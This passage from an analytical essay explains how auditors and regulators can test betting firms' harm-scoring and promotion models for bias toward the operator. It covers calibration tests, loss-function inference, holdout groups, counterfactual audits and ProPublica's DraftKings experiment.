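The model misses two-thirds of the cases among the customers the operator would least like to restrict. An auditor should therefore repeat the test for groups of customers who are worth different amounts to the operator.

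The Weather Channel's forecasts are an example of bias in one direction. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 American locations. Near-term forecasts between 40 and 90% were well calibrated, but overall the channel predicted rain too often, especially from April to September. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver attributes this to viewers blaming the forecaster for unexpected rain but hardly minding an unexpectedly dry day.

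The Weather Channel's bias toward forecasting rain may help it keep viewers' trust, but it may also suit viewers who would rather carry an umbrella unnecessarily than get wet. Testing whether errors run mostly in one direction can reveal a lean but not the reason for it. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) extended the work to almost 13 million forecasts from three providers. In a conference version, Bickel and colleagues note that the channel deliberately avoided forecasts of exactly 50%, so some of its errors came from house policy. Anyone can run such a test on weather forecasts because both the forecasts and the rainfall records are public, but outsiders can't do the same for betting firms, which don't publish their harm scores or data on their customers' problems.

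### Inferring what a forecaster wants to avoid

Some forecasts are amounts instead of probabilities, such as how much a customer will lose next month. An auditor can use the errors in these forecasts to estimate which kind of mistake the forecaster weights more heavily. Economists usually assume that forecasters minimise a particular loss and then test whether the forecasts are rational. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, instead assume that the forecasts are rational and estimate the loss function that would explain them.

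In the simplest version, loss grows in proportion to the error, at a rate of α when the forecast is too low and 1 − α when it is too high. Raising a forecast by a dollar costs 1 − α if the outcome turns out to be lower and saves α if it turns out to be higher. The best forecast balances the two:

(1 − α) × P(outcome below forecast) = α × P(outcome above forecast),

which gives P(outcome below forecast) = α. The share of outcomes that fall below the forecast is therefore an estimate of α.

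Suppose a betting firm tells customers each month how much they are likely to lose, and their actual losses are below the forecast 30% of the time. Then α is 0.3, and the firm behaves as if overstating losses were 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3 times as bad as understating them. A firm that did not want to frighten its customers would make forecasts like these. With 100 independent forecasts, the 95% confidence interval for α runs from about 0.21 to 0.39, so the ratio could be from 1.6 to 3.8.

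The estimate of α depends on the assumed shape of the loss function. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann, who apply the method to oil price forecasts, give a formula that also covers loss functions that grow with the square of the error. In the squared version, α is the share of the total error that comes from forecasts that were too high. The choice of version matters for gambling, where most people lose little and a few lose a lot. If seven customers in ten lose nothing and three lose $100, an honest forecast of the average is $30 each. Seven of the ten outcomes are below that forecast, so the linear version, in which the loss function grows in proportion to the error, gives α = 0.7. This suggests that the firm considers it worse to understate customers' losses than to overstate them. In the squared version, the forecasts are too high by a total of 7 × $30 = $210 and too low by 3 × $70 = $210,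 so α is 0.5, which indicates no lean.

A lean may also be a plain mistake. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) shows that standard tests can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from one that treats some errors as worse than others. The paper therefore estimates the loss function and tests for rationality together. If the betting firm treats overstating as 2.3 times as bad as understating, about 30% of outcomes should fall below the forecast, whatever the firm knew beforehand. If the share is 10% after a month of large errors and 50% after a month of small ones, no single α fits, and the model is probably just poor. Even if one α does fit, it only describes how the firm behaves, and the auditor still has to find out why.

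### Thresholds and promotions

A model can pass all these tests and still serve the operator, because the tests cover only the score, not how the operator uses it. In the earlier example of a thousand users with a 30% risk, one operator helped all of them and another helped none, but both used the same accurate model.

The auditor can work backwards from the threshold to the costs it implies. The threshold formula given earlier rearranges to

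cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss = p* / (1 − p*).

A firm that intervenes only when a customer's estimated probability of problem gambling exceeds 0.80 is treating a false alarm as four times as bad as a missed problem gambler. At a threshold of 0.95, the ratio is 19. An auditor can ask the firm why annoying a healthy customer is 19 times worse than ignoring an addicted one, and whether it counted its own revenue when it set the threshold.

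Staff may not follow the written policy, so it is better to find the threshold in the firm's records, as the score at which interventions become common. The auditor can then calculate what share of customers just below it later developed a problem. If the share is 25%, the firm has accepted a one-in-four risk. This check works even when the scores are badly calibrated. If the firm's support team can phone only 50 people a week, that could justify a high threshold for phone calls, but not for taking customers off a marketing list, which needs no call.

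Another check measures the share of bonus money that goes to the tenth of customers with the highest harm scores. A firm could fairly object that heavy players get more bonuses everywhere and also have more problems. The auditor should therefore also check whether customers with higher harm scores get more bonuses than others who stake similar amounts.

| Monthly stakes | Average bonus, low harm score | Average bonus, high harm score |
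|---|---|---|
| Under $500 | $5 | $12 |
| $500 to $5,000 | $30 | $48 |
| Over $5,000 | $200 | $210 |

High scorers get more at every level of stakes, so heavy play can't fully explain why they get more. But staking a lot can itself be a symptom, so comparing only people with similar stakes hides that part of the overlap. An auditor should report the results both with and without adjusting for stakes.

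ProPublica's *Our Reporter Spent 10 Weeks Gambling on DraftKings* (2026) cites a Connecticut study that attributed 51% of the state's sports betting revenue to problem gamblers. If that share is anywhere near typical, a system that rewards the most profitable customers will reward many problem gamblers, even if the firm isn't looking for them.

An overlap test would count the customers who are VIPs and meet the company's criteria for potential problem gambling at the same time. DraftKings customer Joe Early seems to have been one. *He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026) reports that he wagered more than a million dollars in two years and lost more than $100,000. As he rose to the company's second-highest VIP tier, he crossed thresholds that DraftKings says it uses to identify potential problem gamblers. The company sent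 him nearly 300 responsible gaming messages, and he says it was also sending him a stream of promotions at the time. DraftKings could run the test now, since it needs only its own thresholds and its VIP list.

### Models that firms did not build

An auditor can't run calibration or overlap tests on a harm score that doesn't exist, so they should ask for a list of every model the firm has proposed, built or shelved. The list should give what each model was meant to forecast, which data it used and, if it was shelved, who stopped it and why. At DraftKings, such a list would have included both the elasticity model and three abandoned attempts to predict problem gambling.

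With a register, firms might stop putting proposals in writing. A register also makes a company that tried and gave up look worse than one that never tried, although the second may have treated its customers no better. The auditor could avoid these problems by starting from the data. For every revenue model, the firm would have to say what harm it could forecast from the same records, and why it doesn't do so. Where the firm has no model of that harm, the auditor could fit a simple one to a sample of accounts, as the researchers in France and Quebec did.

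### Requiring a holdout group

An overlap test shows who received a promotion but not how it affected them. To measure the effect, a regulator could require the operator to keep a holdout group that gets no personalised promotions, and compare its deposits, losses and gambling problems with everyone else's.

The test groups have to be fairly large, because serious harm is uncommon. If 2.0% of customers develop a problem with promotions and 1.5% without them, a test needs about 10,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large betting company can easily run a test that size, but a small one can't. Losses are easier to compare, although a few very large ones can distort the average.

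Customers have less reason to complain about missing some bonuses than about missing a safety warning. A firm may still object that the holdout group would get a worse product, as Slingshot does with its chatbot Ash. A holdout is also easy to spoil, because a VIP host may text a free bet to a customer in the group, or the customer may take a rival's bonus. A three-month comparison can miss an addiction that takes a year to develop, so the same people should stay in the group for a long time.

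### When the operator's actions spoil the data

An effective intervention can make an accurate harm model appear to overestimate risk. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 users a 30% risk each, and the firm then caps their deposits, so that only 150 develop a problem instead of 300. The signed test gives a z of about −10, as if the model had greatly exaggerated the danger. An auditor who overlooks the caps might recommend a higher risk threshold for imposing them, which would remove protection from users who benefit from it.

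If the firm keeps retraining its model, the retraining can hide the error. *Performative Prediction* describes how, in the 1950s, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon answered Morgenstern's pessimism about economic forecasts. They proved that if outcomes respond smoothly to a forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after people react to it.

For example, a group of gamblers has a 40% risk without help, and the firm gives more help the higher their score, so that

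actual rate = 0.40 − 0.5 × score.

Suppose 40% of a group of users would develop a problem without help. When a model scores them at 40%, the firm helps them so much that only 20% do. Retrained on that result, the model scores them at 20%, the firm helps less, and the rate rises to 30%. Further rounds of retraining give rates of 25% and then 27.5%, and the rate settles at about 27%. The forecast now matches the outcome and passes every calibration test, but it would badly understate the risk if someone cut the help to save money, because the risk without help is still 40%.

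The auditor can measure the risk using records from before the firm began to intervene, or by asking the firm to vary the amount of help slightly at random. Withholding all help from a high-risk group just to measure the risk would be hard to justify.

Labels cause a different problem, because the operator decides what counts as harm. If 500 customers have a gambling problem but staff have recorded only 200 of them, a model that forecasts 200 cases will look calibrated. The missing 300 may include the most valuable customers, whom staff had the least incentive to question. A signed test based on the operator's own labels can't detect this undercount.

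The best check is to survey a random sample of customers with a standard questionnaire, such as the PGSI, and compare their answers with the firm's labels. Such a survey is expensive, and people in serious trouble may be the least likely to reply. But even a survey of 2,000 customers should be enough to distinguish a rate of 2% from a rate of 5%.

### ProPublica's test of DraftKings

Outsiders who have none of these records can test a system by becoming customers. ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, gave its reporter Jake Pearson more than $20,000 to bet like a problem gambler on DraftKings and FanDuel for ten weeks during the 2026 basketball playoffs. *Inside Our $22K Sports Betting Experiment* (Pearson, Riordan Seville and Sussman, 2026) describes how he bet early, late and often, and chased his losses with bigger bets. Addiction specialists, recovering gamblers and professional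 bettors advised him.

Pearson lost $10,000 on DraftKings. About a week in, he lost $1,800 on basketball in one night, and the next day an email welcomed him to the "VIP Showcase", a trial of the company's VIP programme. Pearson and Alcantara report that his first responsible gaming prompt came after he had lost thousands of dollars. DraftKings sent it because the law required it, not because of how he had been betting. He clicked "I Understand" and kept betting. He later made 64 bets on tennis in two hours and played 500 rounds of blackjack in a weekend.

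Pearson was a VIP with a personal host after three weeks and about $6,000 in losses, according to *I Investigated the Online Sports Betting Industry. DraftKings Shut Down My Account* (Pearson, 2026). DraftKings sent him about 30 responsible gaming messages. Lori Kalani, its chief responsible gaming officer, told him that the system had "worked the way it was supposed to". In October the chief executive, Jason Robins, told a CNBC journalist that he had looked at the whole betting history and was "pretty proud of how we handled it".

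Late that month DraftKings closed Pearson's account, which he had not used for months, and sent him a cheque for the remaining 94 cents. *DraftKings Closes Account of ProPublica Reporter* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the company did this on the day he sent questions for an article about regulators' interest in it. DraftKings gave no reason. The timing looks like retaliation but does not prove it.

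State officials responded quickly to the test. Pearson (2026), in *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings*, reports that Louisiana's gaming board postponed renewing DraftKings' five-year licence and gave it a four-month permit while investigators looked into the company. The board cited this investigation and the one by The New York Times. Ohio proposed limiting when betting apps may advertise to customers who have opted into responsible gaming tools. Pearson had used such tools and still received promotions.

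### What one account can prove

Pearson's single account shows that a customer who chased losses for a week could get a VIP invitation despite the company's safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Even if only 5% of such customers got an invitation, Pearson would have had a one-in-twenty chance of getting one. If 20 testers had all been invited, the rate would almost certainly be above 85%.

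Testers also cannot tell from one account what triggered the invitation. DraftKings may invite everybody who stakes a certain amount, whether or not they chase losses. Testers could check this by working in pairs. Both members of a pair would bet the same total on the same events, but one would raise the stakes after every loss while the other kept them level. If only the loss-chasers were invited, the pattern of betting would be the likely cause. If both were invited, the company would seem to be rewarding the amount bet and ignoring the warning signs. Twenty pairs could easily lose hundreds of thousands of dollars. The testers would also have to be real people, because betting firms verify identities.

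The single case is more informative because DraftKings' executives reviewed the account and approved of what had happened, rather than calling it a fault they would fix. Their approval suggests that the invitation followed from the design. Their defence also relies on the number of messages the company sent, which was 30, or 300 in Early's case. That number doesn't measure whether anybody gambled less, which a holdout group could also test.

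ProPublica has since asked DraftKings and FanDuel customers to download their betting histories with a browser extension and share them, which could provide a larger sample than one reporter can. People with a grievance are more likely to take part, so the volunteers will not be typical, but comparing them with each other could still show which betting patterns tend to precede an offer.

### An experiment through the browser

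An auditor who only collects records still has to guess at causes. In *An Engine Not a Camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran a randomised experiment on a search engine without its operator's cooperation. They wrote a browser extension that more than 80 volunteers installed. When a volunteer searched, the extension sometimes rearranged the results before they appeared, for example by swapping the first and second. It chose the arrangement at random and recorded which position the volunteer clicked.

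Over tens of thousands of clicks, moving Google's top result down one place reduced that result's clicks by around 40%. Because the extension made the change at random, the quality of the result cannot explain the drop. The experiment puts a lower limit on Google's performative power over clicks. Hardt and colleagues had pointed out that such an estimate requires no knowledge of the firm's objective or of whether the firm achieves it. That helps an outside auditor, but it also means the experiment measures how much Google could influence clicks, not whether it favours itself.

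The same method could work on promotions. Auditors could use a browser extension to hide a random half of a betting site's bonus offers from volunteers, then compare their losses in weeks with and without offers. This would let outsiders estimate uplift, the quantity that DraftKings' elasticity model reportedly forecast. It would be harder for offers made in phone apps, which do not allow extensions, or texted by VIP hosts. Volunteers who know that offers are being hidden may also look for them.

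### Counterfactual audits

Another approach is to give an algorithm two versions of the same user and see whether it treats them differently. Cen and Shah (2021) worked out how to do this for social media feeds in *Regulating Algorithmic Filtering on Social Media*. Their audit has four steps:

1. The regulator names pairs of inputs that should lead to similar feeds, such as two users who differ only in a characteristic the platform should ignore.
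2. The auditor obtains the feeds that the algorithm produces for each pair.
3. The auditor estimates what a very impressionable reader would come to believe from each feed.
4. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the platform fails.

The auditor needs only the inputs and outputs, so the platform can keep its code secret. Cen and Shah show that meeting the audit's requirement need not hurt the platform much, because the platform can often do so by showing more varied content. The audit's main weakness is that somebody has to decide which differences should not matter.

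The choice of what to change in a counterfactual audit is sometimes easy. The British rule on insurance renewals is effectively a counterfactual test, since it compares the renewal price with what the same person would pay as a new customer. For a chatbot, the auditor could mark one book as sponsored, then another, and check whether the recommendation changes to the sponsored book. The Instacart test compared what different people saw at the same moment, but a counterfactual audit could also have changed one shopper's order history and kept everything else the same.

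For a betting firm, an auditor could submit two invented records with the same stakes and losses, only one of which shows signs of loss-chasing. The regulator might want the customer who shows those signs to get fewer offers, so the auditor would test for that difference rather than for equal treatment. The records also have to be plausible. A customer's habits affect dozens of inputs, and changing only one of them can produce a record unlike any the model was trained on.

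### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a legal right to some internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for data that is not public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The detailed rules list A/B test results and pricing data as examples of what researchers may request, and both would be very useful for detecting a lean toward the operator.

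The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include risks to mental well-being, public health and consumer protection. A platform can ask the regulator to change a data request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. Scoring models are often trade secrets, so requests for data about them could lead to long disputes. Enforcement has begun with the separate duty to let researchers use public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches that included obstructing such access.

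Article 40 would help little with most of the cases described earlier. It covers large marketplaces such as Amazon and Temu, but not an insurer, bank or casino that sells its own products, because the Act doesn't count these as online platforms. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service, or its search function, as very large. The article also gives researchers access to data but doesn't let them run experiments, so they can study only the tests the platform chose to run.

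### Auditors who depend on the firm

The same Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services connected with the audit in the previous 12 months, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or take a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still chooses the auditor, so an auditor that reports too many problems might not be hired again.

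An experiment with polluting factories suggests that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. These auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the real ones were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors became much more honest, and the factories then polluted less.

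A gambling regulator could charge operators a levy and assign the auditors itself. Rechecking an audit would be harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because a second auditor would need access to the same customer records. An operator's own staff know more than outside auditors, but the DraftKings employees who raised concerns about problem gamblers had no power to act on them.

### Gaming the audit

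A firm that knows how it will be tested can prepare for the test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A betting firm could give suspected testers more warnings and fewer bonuses, or show auditors a different model from the one it uses on customers. Auditors can guard against this by comparing the output of the model they are shown with live records, and by not announcing which accounts they are watching.

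Firms can also meet a statistical target without changing much. A model can understate harm among heavy spenders and overstate it among everyone else, so that the total is still correct, as in the earlier table. A firm can meet a target for warnings by sending hundreds that nobody reads. Auditors can make this harder by choosing which customer groups and outcomes to check after the firm has handed over its data.

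A firm can also block outside testers. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers after their browser extension had collected political advertisements from volunteers. DraftKings closed Pearson's account only after the test ended, but it could close the next reporter's account sooner. A law protecting honest testing, even where a company's terms forbid it, would make outside audits much more dependable.

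### Matching the test to the bias

The operator's interest can enter at several places, and no single test covers them all. The table matches each place with the check most likely to detect it there.

| Where the bias is | Test | Data needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models exist | List of models proposed, built and shelved | Internal documents, staff interviews | Firms stop writing proposals down |
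| What the label counts as harm | Comparison with an independent survey | Survey answers matched to accounts | People in trouble don't reply |
| Errors in the forecast | Signed calibration, loss-function inference | Scores and later outcomes | The firm's own actions change the outcomes |
| Threshold | Implied costs, harm rate just below the line | Scores, interventions, outcomes | A shortage of staff can look like bias |
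| Who gets the promotion | Overlap test | Promotions, stakes and harm scores | High stakes may be a cause or a symptom |
| How similar users are treated | Counterfactual audit, paired test accounts | Ability to submit invented users, or volunteers | The firm recognises the test |
| What the action does to users | Holdout group, browser experiment | Random assignment and long follow-up | Slow harm appears after the test ends |
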